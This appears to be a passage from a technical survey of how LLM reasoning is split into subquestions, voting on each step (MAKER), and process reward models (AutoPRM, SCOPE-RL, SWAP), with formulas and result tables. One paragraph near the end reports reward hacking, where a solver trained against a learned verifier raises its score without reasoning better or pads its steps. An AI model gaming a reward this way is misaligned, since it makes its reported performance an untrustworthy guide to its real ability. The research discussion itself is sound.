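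Nadgir and colleagues tested their account of splitting mainly on small transformers and artificial problems. The transformers made the fewest errors when every step had the same number of options. Using more steps than a problem needed hurt performance when each step had few options and improved it when each step had many, as the formula implies.

For real models, they changed the prompt to get longer or shorter reasoning from Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K and MATH problems, and from DeepSeek-V3 on AIME problems. Errors were usually lowest at an intermediate length, but the hardest AIME problems showed no clear minimum. They also chose the grouping of AIME problems that gave the clearest signal, which makes the AIME pattern less convincing. They acknowledge that the results don't definitively prove an optimal length exists. The experiments varied the length of the text, so they didn't test the specific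 predictions of *e*^(*d*/2) options and (2/*d*) ln *N* steps in large language models.

### Measurements on explicit subquestions

Chen and colleagues tried several values of ε on GSM8K and found that AutoPRM's final answers were most accurate at 0.8, or four-fifths of the full list of subquestions. They used 0.8 in all their main tests, including those on MATH and StrategyQA, for which they report no comparison of different values.

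This result is not evidence that larger subquestions work better. AutoPRM learned lower values of ε from lists with some subquestions dropped, so 0.8 may do best because it removes padding. The list at 0.8 is also less than two subquestions shorter than a full list, even for the longest GSM8K solutions. AutoPRM samples several answers to each subquestion and uses a trained verifier to help choose among them, so the best value could be different for a solver whose answers are not checked. The experiment used only LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters.

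The scoring model in *OmniVerifier-C1* also did best with a moderate number of subquestions. It rates how well an image matches a description by the share of yes-or-no subquestions it answers with "yes". On 200 test samples, its average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.083 with up to 10 subquestions, 0.039 with 11 to 20, and 0.072 with 21 to 30.

A wrong answer to one of 15 subquestions shifts the score by a fifteenth and doesn't affect the other 14 answers, so errors don't accumulate as they do in a chain of calculations. With only five subquestions, the same mistake would shift the score by a fifth, which is one reason a coarse split can be less accurate.

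The paper illustrates redundant subquestions with the description "A red apple is placed on a table". Three subquestions cover it by asking whether there is an apple, whether it is red and whether it is on a table. An image of a green apple on a table should score 2/3. If the model also asks whether the apple is a fruit and whether it is round, both answers are correctly yes and the score rises to 4/5, though the image is the same. The researchers also found that long lists more often broke the required output format. The optimum of 11 to 20 is therefore little guide to how many subquestions a mathematics problem needs, but padding is a risk there too.

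### Checking every step

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the finest possible split and controlled errors by voting on every step. Its system, MAKER, solves the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player moves a pile of discs from one peg to another using a third peg, moving one disc at a time and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models usually succeeded with up to five or six discs but almost never with more.

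MAKER uses a separate model call for every move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the discs, and the model replies with the next move and the resulting position. A program passes these on to the next call, so the model never has to read the full history of moves.

The program repeats each call until one reply has *k* more votes than any other. Suppose a reply is correct with probability *p*, which must be above one half, and all the wrong replies agree with one another, which is the worst case. The correct reply then wins with probability

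1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

For a task with *s* steps, of which each call handles *m*, the probability of finishing without an error is

*P* = (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)^(−*s*/*m*),

and the expected cost is about

*csk*/(*p*ᵐ⁻¹(2*p* − 1)),

where *c* is the cost of generating one step once.

For 100 steps with *p* = 0.99 and one step per call, the chance of getting every step right without voting is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. If voting on each step continues until one answer leads by 3, a vote goes wrong about once in a million times, and the chance of a perfect run rises to 99.99 per cent. This takes about 306 replies instead of 100.

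The required lead grows slowly with the length of the task. At the same reliability per step, a 95 per cent chance of a perfect run requires a lead of 2 for 100 steps and 4 for a million. Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without special reasoning training, which made roughly one error in a thousand steps when its replies were short. With a lead of 3, it completed all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

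### Why voting changes the best split

The next table adds the same vote to Wu and colleagues' formula to show how checking affects the trade-off. It uses the earlier example with 24 operations and *M* = 50, and assumes independent errors. The vote covers both the choice of subquestion and its answer.

| Steps | Correct without voting (per cent) | Correct with a lead of 3 (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
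| 1 | 51.9 | 55.6 |
| 4 | 59.4 | 98.9 |
| 7 | 59.8 | 99.7 |
| 12 | 59.5 | 99.9 |
| 24 | 58.1 | 99.97 |

Seven steps are best without voting, but with voting, accuracy keeps rising until each step contains a single operation. This is because a vote that requires a lead of 3 fails at a rate close to the cube of the error rate for one reply. Halving a step halves that error rate, which cuts failures per vote to about an eighth. With twice as many steps, total failures fall to about a quarter. Voting on the whole problem at once helps little, because the model gets it right barely more than half the time.

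Checking is a reason to split more finely only if it catches bad subquestions as well as wrong answers. If the model votes on the answers but writes each subquestion only once, every step still has a 0.24 per cent chance of a wrong subquestion. The best number of steps then falls from seven to five, because the vote makes larger steps reliable but does not reduce the risk that each extra subquestion adds.

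That problem did not arise in MAKER because people had supplied both the strategy and the steps. In each call, the model only has to apply a rule given in the prompt. It moves the smallest disc one peg clockwise if the previous move involved another disc, and otherwise makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disc. The million correct moves show that a model can carry out a known procedure reliably, but not whether it could have found the procedure or divided it into steps.

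Meyerson and colleagues used multiplication to test a version that writes its own subquestions. The model repeatedly splits a problem into two simpler ones and votes on the split, on the answers to the small problems and on how to combine them. With enough votes, it solved every test problem with two five-digit numbers and reached 95 per cent with six-digit numbers. This result is encouraging, but there are well-known ways to break up a multiplication, and an unfamiliar problem may have none.

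### One step per call, or several?

According to the formulas, the reason to use single steps is that they cost less, which is a weaker reason than MAKER's success might suggest. At a fixed lead, putting more steps into each call doesn't reduce the probability of a perfect run, and even raises it slightly because there are fewer votes to win. But it costs more, because two replies count as the same vote only if they match at every step. Long replies rarely match, so more votes are wasted.

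At *p* = 0.99, using 10 steps per call costs only about 9 per cent more than using one. With 100 steps per call, the cost is 2.7 times as high as with one, and with 1,000 it is about 23,000 times as high.

The cost formula also leaves out the cost of reading the prompt, which repeats the same rules and strategy in every call. If reading the prompt costs as much as writing one step, calls with nine or ten steps are the cheapest, at about 40 per cent less than single-step calls. Someone building a similar system should include this cost before choosing the finest split.

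However, *p* may fall as a call gets longer. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) gave models several unrelated AIME problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All the open-weight models tested, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, became less accurate when other problems came first, while the leading closed models were less affected. Golikov and colleagues argue that models need to clear their working context between parts of a problem, and they describe the best size for those parts as an open question.

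The earlier answers in a decomposition are usually relevant, so they may do less harm than unrelated problems. Even so, the result could explain why GPT-2 did poorly when it wrote 24-step solutions in a single context. A fine split is safer when each subquestion gets a fresh context containing only the facts it needs, as in MAKER.

### Errors that voting misses

Voting removes scattered mistakes, but not a mistake that the model makes most of the time. In a preliminary test, Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random steps and found none that it got wrong both times. In the full run, the model did repeat mistakes on some steps. At step 10,241, the program needed 18 votes to settle on a move. The top disc on one peg was disc 2, but in several replies the model read the list of discs from the wrong end and took disc 14, at the bottom, to be the top one. It then put disc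 13 on that peg, which is against the rules.

To reduce such repeated errors, the program discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format, and requests a new one. About one in ten replies longer than roughly 700 tokens was wrong. In one, the model misread the position of the discs and repeated the same reasoning until it reached the limit. Fixing the format automatically would have saved some calls, but it left more steps where the first two votes were both wrong.

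This kind of checking also needs replies that a program can compare. A program can tell whether two puzzle moves match, but two correct paragraphs of a proof can use different words. Meyerson and colleagues suggest having a language model judge whether two replies mean the same thing, which would add a new source of error.

### Finding a setting for a new task

Both theories provide a starting point but not a number that a user can apply directly, since nobody knows *C*, *M* or *d* for a new model and task. If nothing checks the steps, it makes sense to begin with a few subquestions of similar difficulty, and to use fewer for a stronger model of the same kind. If the subquestions are only hints, as in A²D, about two may be enough, because the solver works out the smaller steps itself.

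The next step is to try several widely spaced settings on problems with known answers, since results near the optimum are often too similar to tell apart. With 200 problems and an accuracy of about 60 per cent, the standard error is 3.5 points. A test of that size could easily miss the difference of less than two points between 7 and 24 steps in the unchecked example, but it would almost certainly detect the 28-point difference between GPT-2's solutions with 5 and 24 steps. The test should use the final system's solver, context and checks, since changing any of them can move the optimum.

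When a program can vote on individual steps, measuring a step's reliability costs less than running the whole task. Meyerson and colleagues estimated *p* for several models on a sample of steps and used the cost formula to choose one before starting the full puzzle. Neither the model with the lowest price per token nor o3-mini, the most accurate of the commercial models they compared, was the cheapest for the task. The model with the lowest price per token needed more votes because of its errors.

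Another option is to sample solutions of different lengths and choose among them afterwards. Wu and colleagues group the solutions to a question by number of steps, then take a vote among the three groups whose answers agree most. With two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, this did better than ordinary self-consistency on 100 questions from GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The method doesn't require knowing the correct answer, but as with any vote, the result can be wrong if many solutions make the same mistake.

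Lee and colleagues predict the best solution length from the number of updates and states in a problem, and discard solutions whose length is far from it. This raised average accuracy from 94.3 to 97.0 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and from 96.3 to 97.5 for o3-mini, but made no difference for Llama-3.1-8B. The prediction needs earlier results from the same model on the same kind of task, and a problem whose updates someone can count. Updates are easy to count in a puzzle or a simple program, but for a question like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" the count depends on how someone splits the question.

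## Answering the subquestions and learning from checked answers

The Tobias subquestions leave out most of the figures needed to answer them, so the solver has to find those figures elsewhere in its prompt.

### What the solver may see

Least-to-most prompting gives the solver the whole problem and every earlier answer, so no fact is missing. But the solver may then ignore the subquestion. For example, a model trained by Liang and colleagues worked out an entire competition problem under the first subquestion. The solver also sees any wrong earlier answers and facts irrelevant to the current subquestion. The prompt for AutoPRM's solver includes a warning that a solution "may not use all the conditions" in the question.

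RDD gives each worker only the text written for it and the answers it needs. This keeps prompts short, but the decomposer has to identify in advance what each subquestion requires. If it passed on Tobias's total and his mowing money but omitted the allowance, the worker would calculate $110 − $60 = $50, and nothing in its prompt would indicate that a figure was missing.

A solver can work from a subquestion alone if the subquestion includes the facts needed to answer it. In an example from a prompt that Chen and colleagues used to collect training data, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The subquestion repeats the three egg counts, leaves out the price and asks how many eggs she sells a day.

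Each restatement can lose a fact, and the solver isn't told how its answer will be used. If it is asked what Tobias gets from his $5 monthly allowance, it might answer "$5 a month", which is true but useless to a later step that needs the total for three months. Chen and colleagues call this kind of drift "task oblivion". Hiding the problem from the solver also affects whether the final answer really came from the written sub-answers, which the next section discusses.

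### How AutoPRM answers one subquestion

When AutoPRM's solver answers a subquestion, its input also includes the next subquestion and the sub-answers so far. Chen and colleagues call this context-guided decoding. It resembles fill-in-the-middle, in which a model uses the text on both sides of a gap to fill it.

This helps with the subquestion about shovelling, because "He earned $7 per driveway" is a possible answer but not a useful one when the next subquestion is how many driveways he shovelled. It helps less with the allowance, because the next subquestion is about mowing and doesn't indicate that three months matter. Chen and colleagues' formula for the solver's input also leaves out the original problem. The solver probably sees it anyway, because it needs the facts and their wider description treats the problem as the start of the solution so far.

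For each subquestion on the decomposer's list, the system does the following:

1. It takes the *k* partial solutions it has kept so far and samples *m* candidate answers to continue each one.
2. It gives every candidate a score, which is the solver's probability of writing that answer multiplied by the verifier's probability that the answer is correct.
3. If all *mk* scores are below a threshold, τ, it abstains from answering the problem.
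4. Otherwise it keeps the *k* candidates with the highest scores and moves on.

In symbols, the score of a candidate *s*ₜ is

*P*(*s*ₜ | *s*₁, …, *s*ₜ₋₁, *q*ₜ, *q*ₜ₊₁) × *R*(*s*ₜ),

where *q*ₜ is the current subquestion, *q*ₜ₊₁ is the next one and *R* is the verifier's probability. Keeping several partial solutions in this way is called beam search.

Suppose the system has reached the shovelling subquestion with *k* = 2, *m* = 2 and τ = 0.1. One partial solution has the right total, $110, and the other has forgotten the change and has $95. With invented probabilities, the four candidates might be:

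| Total so far | Candidate answer | Solver | Verifier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $110 | 110 − 15 − 60 = $35 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| $110 | $7 per driveway | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| $95 | 95 − 15 − 60 = $20 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| $95 | 95 − 60 = $35 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

The system keeps the first and third candidates. If it had used only the solver's probability, the wrong answer of $20 would have ranked first. That candidate stays because its subtraction is right and the score covers only the latest sub-answer. The earlier mistake lowers the score only if the verifier detects it. At the last subquestion, $20 doesn't divide evenly by $7, so the verifier has another chance to reject the candidate.

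The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it usually falls as the text gets longer. Unless the system corrects for this, both the ranking and the threshold favour short answers. Chen and colleagues don't mention a correction, and they don't report the value of τ or how often the system abstained.

### Labelling sub-answers automatically

The verifier learns from answers that a program has already marked. Chen and colleagues have the solver answer the subquestions, and a program compares each result with the correct one in the training data. The program labels a match 1 and anything else 0.

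A check this simple wouldn't work on ordinary chains of thought. Two good chains can calculate different quantities in a different order, so a given step may have no known value to compare it with.

We can compare these labels with other kinds of supervision using a solution to the Tobias problem that contains two mistakes. It leaves out the $15 of change at the start, and later doesn't subtract the $15 allowance. The mistakes cancel out, so the final answer is correct.

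| Sub-answer | Outcome supervision | Human step labels | AutoPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total: $95 | | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Allowance: $15 | | Incorrect | Correct |
| Mowing: $60 | | Incorrect | Correct |
| Shovelling: 95 − 60 = $35 | | Incorrect | Correct |
| Driveways: 35 ÷ 7 = 5 | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |

Outcome supervision marks the whole solution correct. The human-label column follows the procedure Chen and colleagues used for comparison, in which people looked for the first significant error and everything after it counted as incorrect. AutoPRM's labels also mark the total as wrong, without anyone having to read the solution, and mark the allowance and mowing answers as correct. But they miss the second mistake, because the program compares only the results and $35 happens to be right.

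The labels are also less reliable when the known results are wrong or easy to guess. GPT-3.5 wrote the intermediate results for MATH, so its errors can produce wrong labels. For StrategyQA, Chen and colleagues turned open subquestions into yes-or-no questions so that the answers could be checked, but this means a solver that guesses will often be marked correct.

A language model, called the verifier, learns from these examples to write "correct" or "incorrect" after each sub-answer. Its probability of writing "correct" is the *R* in the score. The system needs the verifier because nobody has the intermediate results for a new problem.

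### Retraining on the best answers

Chen and colleagues then improve the solver by expert iteration. The solver writes several candidate answers for each training problem, the verifier scores them, and the solver trains on the ones with the highest scores. The improved solver writes the next set of candidates. The researchers run five rounds and keep the version of the solver that gives the fewest wrong final answers on a separate set of problems.

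This is simpler than the reinforcement learning described earlier, which also makes low-scoring outputs less likely. Here the solver only imitates high-scoring answers. However, if the verifier regularly gives high scores to a certain kind of mistake, the solver will learn to make that mistake more often.

### What AutoPRM achieved

Chen and colleagues ran all their training experiments on LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 model that newer small models far surpass. The figures are percentages of problems with a correct final answer:

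| Training | GSM8K | MATH | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 41.6 | 4.7 | 56.8 |
| Outcome supervision | 52.9 | 6.9 | 58.2 |
| Process supervision with human labels | 56.1 | 10.5 | 65.1 |
| AutoPRM | 59.3 | 13.2 | 66.3 |

(Elsewhere in the paper, the GSM8K figure for outcome supervision is 51.9.) On StrategyQA, AutoPRM leads human labels by only 1.2 points. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model often lacked the facts it needed, which better reasoning can't supply, and suggest using a larger model or a search system.

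The next comparison shows how much comes from the way the system chooses its answers:

| Method | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels, no search | 51.3 | 7.4 |
| AutoPRM, no search | 52.8 | 10.4 |
| Human labels, beam search | 56.1 | 10.5 |
| AutoPRM, beam search using verifier scores | 58.2 | 11.9 |
| … also using the solver's probability | 58.9 | 12.7 |
| … also showing the next subquestion | 59.3 | 13.2 |

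Beam search adds 5.4 points on GSM8K, far more than any later addition. Showing the next subquestion adds 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. With the same kind of beam search, AutoPRM scores higher than the method using human labels, by 2.1 points on GSM8K and 1.4 on MATH. But AutoPRM also trained on subquestions, so its lead doesn't show that automatic labels are better than human ones.

Beam search also complicates a comparison with MetaMath, a LLaMA-2 model trained on a larger set of rewritten problems. With MetaMath's data, AutoPRM scored 70.8 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 66.4 for MetaMath. But AutoPRM used a beam of eight while MetaMath generated a single answer, and the 4.4-point difference is smaller than the gain from beam search described above.

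Retraining seems to have barely improved the solver's accuracy on individual subquestions. It answered 71.2 per cent of GSM8K subquestions correctly before retraining and 72.0 per cent after. On MATH, its accuracy rose from 14.5 to 14.7 per cent. Most of the solver's skill at subquestions therefore came from supervised training on the collected pairs. Chen and colleagues don't report whole-problem accuracy before retraining, which would show the effect of retraining more directly. The MATH figures also suggest that the subquestions were often still too hard for this model, since its accuracy on them was hardly higher than on whole problems.

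### Feedback without known intermediate results

AutoPRM needs a known result for every subquestion in its training data, but most problems come with only a final answer. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) lists three common sources of step labels: people, sampled continuations of a partial solution, and automated judges. Human labelling is expensive at this scale. PRM800K, the most widely used human-labelled set, has 800,000 step labels but covers only 12,000 problems.

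Math-Shepherd labels each step by having a model finish the solution from that point several times and checking whether it reaches the known final answer. *AdaptiveStep* (2025) describes a version in which a step counts as good if any continuation reaches that answer. This measures whether the problem is still solvable from that point, not whether the step is right. The wrong total of $95 could pass, because a continuation might correct it or make the second mistake that cancels it. If each continuation from a wrong step has a one-in-ten chance of reaching the right answer, the step has a 57 per cent chance of passing with eight continuations.

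Continuations also take a lot of computation. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) instead measures how much a step changes the model's preference for the correct answer over a plausible wrong one. This cuts labelling time and computation by more than 80 per cent. Another method, PRIME, has no separate labelling stage. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), it derives step rewards from final-answer labels and updates the reward model while the solver trains.

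All of these automatic methods need the correct final answer. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) avoid this by having a 32-billion-parameter model check each solution 16 times and taking a majority vote on every step. Their own labels for 788 steps matched the vote 89 per cent of the time and a single check 76 per cent of the time. A verifier trained on the voted labels scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step, compared with 66.4 for one trained on labels from a model that could see the correct answer. Rahman and colleagues think seeing the answer biased the labels, because the model tended to approve flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly.

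They also trained a 7-billion-parameter solver using a verifier's final verdict on each solution as the reward. The solver averaged 47.4 per cent on six mathematics tests when the verifier explained its judgement of each step, and 44.1 per cent when the verifier gave only judgements. It averaged 43.9 per cent when the reward was a match with the known answer. Since neither verifier was used to reward steps separately, the result doesn't show that doing so is better.

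Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, also use no step labels or known answers. They put a plus sign after each step before a suspected error and a minus sign after the suspect step, and read off the probability that a language model gives to each sign. Suppose the probabilities of a plus after three steps are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6. The score for a first error at step 2 is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, while the score for no error is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.16, so step 2 is the likelier culprit. (The paper adds logarithms, which gives the same ranking.)

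The method scores several solutions together because the language model evaluates them more accurately when it can compare them. It then trains a verifier to find the high-scoring positions. The verifier was up to 15 percentage points more accurate at finding the first error in a solution than the same language model evaluating solutions one at a time.

A solver trained against any learned verifier may find ways to raise its score without reasoning better, which is called reward hacking. For this reason, *VeriGate* (2026) warns against relying on such verifiers as the main reward. Gadetsky and colleagues found that reward hacking was rarer and milder with their verifier than with one trained on human labels, but it still happened.

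The choice of reward can make this worse. One reward that Rahman and colleagues tested includes the share of steps that the verifier marks correct, which encourages padding and splitting problems too finely. If three of a solution's five steps are correct, adding five trivial correct steps raises the share from 60 to 80 per cent.

### Rewarding sub-answers in order

In the training method SCOPE-RL, a stronger model receives the problem and its final answer, then writes subquestions with answers, under instructions to avoid trivial ones. The solver receives only the subquestions, and a program checks its replies against the hidden answers, so this stage doesn't use a learned verifier.

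Liu and colleagues pay half the reward for sub-answers and half for the final answer. With *m* subquestions before the main one, the reward is

*R* = ½ × *L*/*m* + ½ × *F*,

where *L* is the number of correct sub-answers before the first mistake. *F* is 1 if every sub-answer and the final answer are correct, and 0 otherwise. If a solver answers the first two of four subquestions correctly, gets the third wrong and the fourth right, it earns ½ × 2/4 = 0.25.

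They trained Qwen3-8B on 2,400 problems and compared several rewards. Accuracy is the average over four mathematics and science tests:

| Subquestions in the training prompt | What earns a reward | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| No | Final answer | 55.8 |
| Yes | Final answer | 57.6 |
| Yes | Each correct sub-answer, counted separately | 60.2 |
| Yes | Correct sub-answers up to the first mistake | 65.9 |

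These results are better evidence for rewarding sub-answers than AutoPRM's, because the last three rows use the same kind of subquestions. Requiring earlier answers to be correct adds more than the other two changes together. It stops the solver from earning credit for later answers it guessed. The Tobias solution with two cancelling mistakes would earn nothing, although three of its first four sub-answers match the known results.

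The rule is too strict when subquestions don't depend on one another. A solver that gets Tobias's total wrong receives no credit for correctly working out his mowing money, which doesn't depend on the total. This should rarely matter for SCOPE-RL. People checked 200 of its decompositions and found that every later subquestion used an earlier result.

### How large a rewarded step should be

A system has to divide an ordinary chain of thought into steps before it can reward each one, and many systems split it at line breaks. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) notes that a verifier may then penalise valid reasoning because a split falls in an awkward place, and that the field has no principled way to define a step.

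Single tokens are too small a unit to reward. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026) points out that with token-level rewards, a change in spacing or punctuation can change how credit is divided, even if the reasoning stays the same. One reward for the whole solution is too coarse to show which part helped.

*Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives credit to segments longer than a single token but shorter than a whole solution. It estimates the chance of success before and after each segment by sampling continuations. If 4 in 10 continuations succeed before a segment and 7 in 10 after it, the segment gets credit of 0.3. For short solutions, a segment ends once it contains a fixed number of tokens that the model considered unlikely, since the chance of success is more likely to change at those tokens. This method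 scored 6 to 12 percentage points higher on GSM8K than standard methods that give credit to single tokens or whole solutions.

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li et al., 2026) provides the most direct test of step size. Its method, SWAP, trains reasoning models to write less without losing accuracy. SWAP cuts the reasoning into chunks of about the same number of tokens, each ending at a line break. A chunk gets a reward if it raises the model's log-probability of the correct answer above its previous best. If the log-probability starts at −3 and goes to −2, −2.5 and −1.8 after three chunks, their rewards are 1, 0 and 0.2. When a correct solution is longer than usual for its problem, the chunks that helped least receive most of the penalty.

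Chunks with high rewards seem to matter. When Li and colleagues deleted one from a correct solution and let the model finish again, accuracy fell by 11.6 points, compared with 1.3 points when they deleted a low-reward chunk.

In experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, chunks of about 350 tokens gave the best accuracy on three of four mathematics tests, while 450 was best on AIME 2025. On a 500-problem portion of MATH, accuracy was 86.5 per cent with 350-token chunks, 83.6 with 150-token chunks and 79.3 with single sentences. Very small chunks make it hard to estimate how much each one contributes, and large chunks mix useful and useless text. On AIME 2024, increasing the chunk size from 350 to 650 tokens lowered accuracy from 34 to 29 per cent and made solutions more than 50 per cent longer.

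Chunks can also be longer than 350 tokens. SWAP allows at most 25 chunks per solution, so any solution longer than 8,750 tokens gets larger ones. Before training, the model's solutions to AIME 2024 problems averaged about 12,600 tokens.

SWAP needs large chunks partly because it has to estimate what each one contributed. A program can check a known sub-answer however short it is, so the result doesn't mean that subquestions should have 350-token answers. All five sub-answers about Tobias would fit into one chunk of that size.

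## Checking whether a decomposition is good

Correct sub-answers don't help if the subquestions are the wrong ones. A good decomposition passes five tests, and each split of the Tobias problem below fails one of them.

| Test | Failing split | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A solver can answer every subquestion | Total saved? Allowance? Mowing money? Hours spent shovelling? Driveways shovelled? | The problem says nothing about hours |
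| The answers together are enough | Total saved? Allowance? Mowing money? Shovelling money? | The list stops at $35 and never asks for the number of driveways |
| No subquestion is redundant | Total saved? Price of the shoes plus change? Allowance? Mowing money? Shovelling money? Driveways shovelled? | The first two both ask for the same $110 |
| The original question keeps its meaning | Total saved? Allowance? Mowing money? Shovelling money? Driveways shovelled per month? | The answer is 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.7, instead of 5 |
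| Every subquestion comes after those it depends on | Shovelling money? Total saved? Allowance? Mowing money? Driveways shovelled? | The first subquestion needs three figures that come later |

The incomplete split is the list that AutoPRM's rule keeps at ε = 0.8, so training data can fail these tests too.

A failure matters less if the solver sees the whole problem. Such a solver can work out the total even when the subquestions are in the wrong order, and it will probably guess that the John and Tim in Chen and colleagues' printed subquestions are Tobias. A solver in a fresh context can do neither. The original order doesn't matter if each subquestion has labels for the answers it needs, as in RDD, because a program can then sort the subquestions.

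*Decomposition-Driven Multi-Table Retrieval and Reasoning for Numerical Question Answering* (2026) warns that redundant subquestions can mislead later reasoning as well as waste computation. If two subquestions ask for the same total and the solver answers $110 to one and $95 to the other, the next step has two totals to choose from.

### Automating the tests

Some of these failures leave traces in the wording. Khot and colleagues used three measures of word overlap to filter the decompositions that trained ModularQA. All three ignore common words such as "the":

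- **New words (θ).** The number of words in the subquestions that appear in neither the original question nor an earlier answer, divided by the number of words in the original question.
- **Missed words (μ).** The share of words in the original question that appear in no subquestion.
- **Unused answers (ν).** The number of sub-answers that appear in no later subquestion and not in the final answer.

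They kept a decomposition only if θ and μ were each below 0.3, their sum was below 0.4, and ν was 0.

One of their examples is "When was the 44th US President born?", which has four words that count: "44th", "US", "President" and "born". Suppose the subquestions are "Who was the 44th President from Hawaii?" and "When was Barack Obama born?" The word "Hawaii" is new, so θ is 0.25. "US" is missing, so μ is also 0.25, and the sum of 0.5 is too high. If the first subquestion had kept "US", the split would have passed even though it mentions Hawaii.

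The measures detect additions, omissions and unused steps. They also detect some ordering errors, because a name from a later answer counts as a new word. But the good split of the Tobias problem would fail them. "How many driveways did he shovel?" has two words that count, and the subquestions add eight more, such as "allowance" and "lawns", so θ is 4. The subquestions also never quote the earlier answers, so ν is 4. Word overlap is a suitable check when the question names everything required to answer it and the subquestions repeat earlier answers.

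Small changes can also go undetected. In one error, ModularQA asked "When did Killgrew marry?" when the original question was about his marriage to Catherine. When Khot and colleagues used only the new-word measure to choose among candidate decompositions, ModularQA scored 80.5 on DROP and 57.5 on HotpotQA. Adding a trained scoring model raised these scores by 7.4 and 4.3 points. The scoring model was trained on decompositions labelled by whether they led to the right answer, which doesn't guarantee that a decomposition is sound.

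A language model can judge a decomposition's meaning as well as its wording. In *Agent-Oriented Planning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), a model lists the key elements of the original request, matches them to the subtasks, and suggests what to add or remove. The researchers built this check because, even with detailed instructions, the planner produced incomplete or redundant plans for more than 15 per cent of requests. *Hi-Q* (2026) describes a similar check for questions split in two. It looks for omissions, additions and reordering, and rewrites any split that fails.

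The judge in *RISE* (2025) compares two decompositions of the same problem, scoring each from 1 to 5 on conciseness, rationality, sequencing and goal orientation. The scores help to choose between the two, but the higher-scoring decomposition may still be invalid.

Perez and colleagues suggest that when the solver has low confidence in a sub-answer, the subquestion may be badly formed or unanswerable. Low confidence may also just mean that the sub-answer is wrong, so someone still has to look at the subquestion.

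### How often models split questions well

In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-72B split factual questions from six datasets. They read 20 decompositions from each dataset and judged whether each was consistent with the original question and kept its intended chain of reasoning. They accepted 103 of the 120, or 86 per cent. With a sample this size, the true rate could plausibly be between about 79 and 91 per cent.

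Madhwal and colleagues also used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to compare the generated decompositions with reference versions. The generated ones covered 87 per cent of the reference steps and had about 8 per cent more steps on average. They give more weight to their own reading of the decompositions, because an automatic comparison can give a valid split a low score for dividing the work differently.

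Even a reference decomposition that people have checked can stop slightly short of answering the original question. In one printed example, the question is which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. The subquestions cover the founding members, then their capitals, then the northernmost of those cities, so the last answer is Berlin, although the question calls for a country. A final prompt that returns to the original question can fix this.

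Valid subquestions don't guarantee a correct result. *Rethinking Decomposition* (Liao, Gill and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that turn questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. People judged 250 of 258 subquestions valid (97 per cent), but only 93 per cent of the split questions passed, presumably because one bad subquestion was enough to make the whole split fail.

Splitting questions did not significantly improve accuracy in a test of 100 questions about a database of US bridges. GPT-4o was right 90 per cent of the time when it wrote the query directly and 86 per cent when the system split questions by default. With the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, splitting corrected five wrong answers but made six right ones wrong, and it took more than three times as long. The test was small, and the confidence interval for the change in GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy runs from a loss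 of 7.5 points to a gain of 5.5.

In one failure, the system identified the necessary subtasks but combined them wrongly. The question asked for the 15 states with the most bridges, along with each state's rank by average bridge age and by total deck area. The system picked the 15 states first and then ranked them only against one another, instead of against all states. A subquestion that said "among all states" might have prevented this, so a validity check should also cover whether each subquestion specifies what it applies to.

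### When direct and decomposed answers disagree

For their main experiment, Madhwal and colleagues removed bad splits as a source of error by checking every decomposition by hand. They tested nine models on 1,433 factual questions, without a search engine, under three conditions:

- **Direct.** The model receives only the question and gives a short answer.
- **Assistive.** The model receives all the subquestions together and answers them in one reply.
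- **Incremental.** The model answers each subquestion in a separate call, without seeing the original question. A last call combines the answers. This is factored answering with a fixed decomposition.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the models on three of the datasets. Bamboogle is a small set of questions that each require more than one fact.

| Model | Dataset | Direct | Assistive | Incremental |
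|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Bamboogle | 12.2 | 37.4 | 32.8 |
| | HotpotQA | 21.7 | 22.6 | 16.4 |
| | MuSiQue | 11.7 | 13.5 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Bamboogle | 45.5 | 72.4 | 68.3 |
| | HotpotQA | 41.3 | 46.0 | 42.8 |
| | MuSiQue | 24.5 | 34.0 | 31.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | Bamboogle | 84.6 | 87.8 | 87.0 |
| | HotpotQA | 73.7 | 72.5 | 70.7 |
| | MuSiQue | 53.9 | 54.3 | 46.1 |

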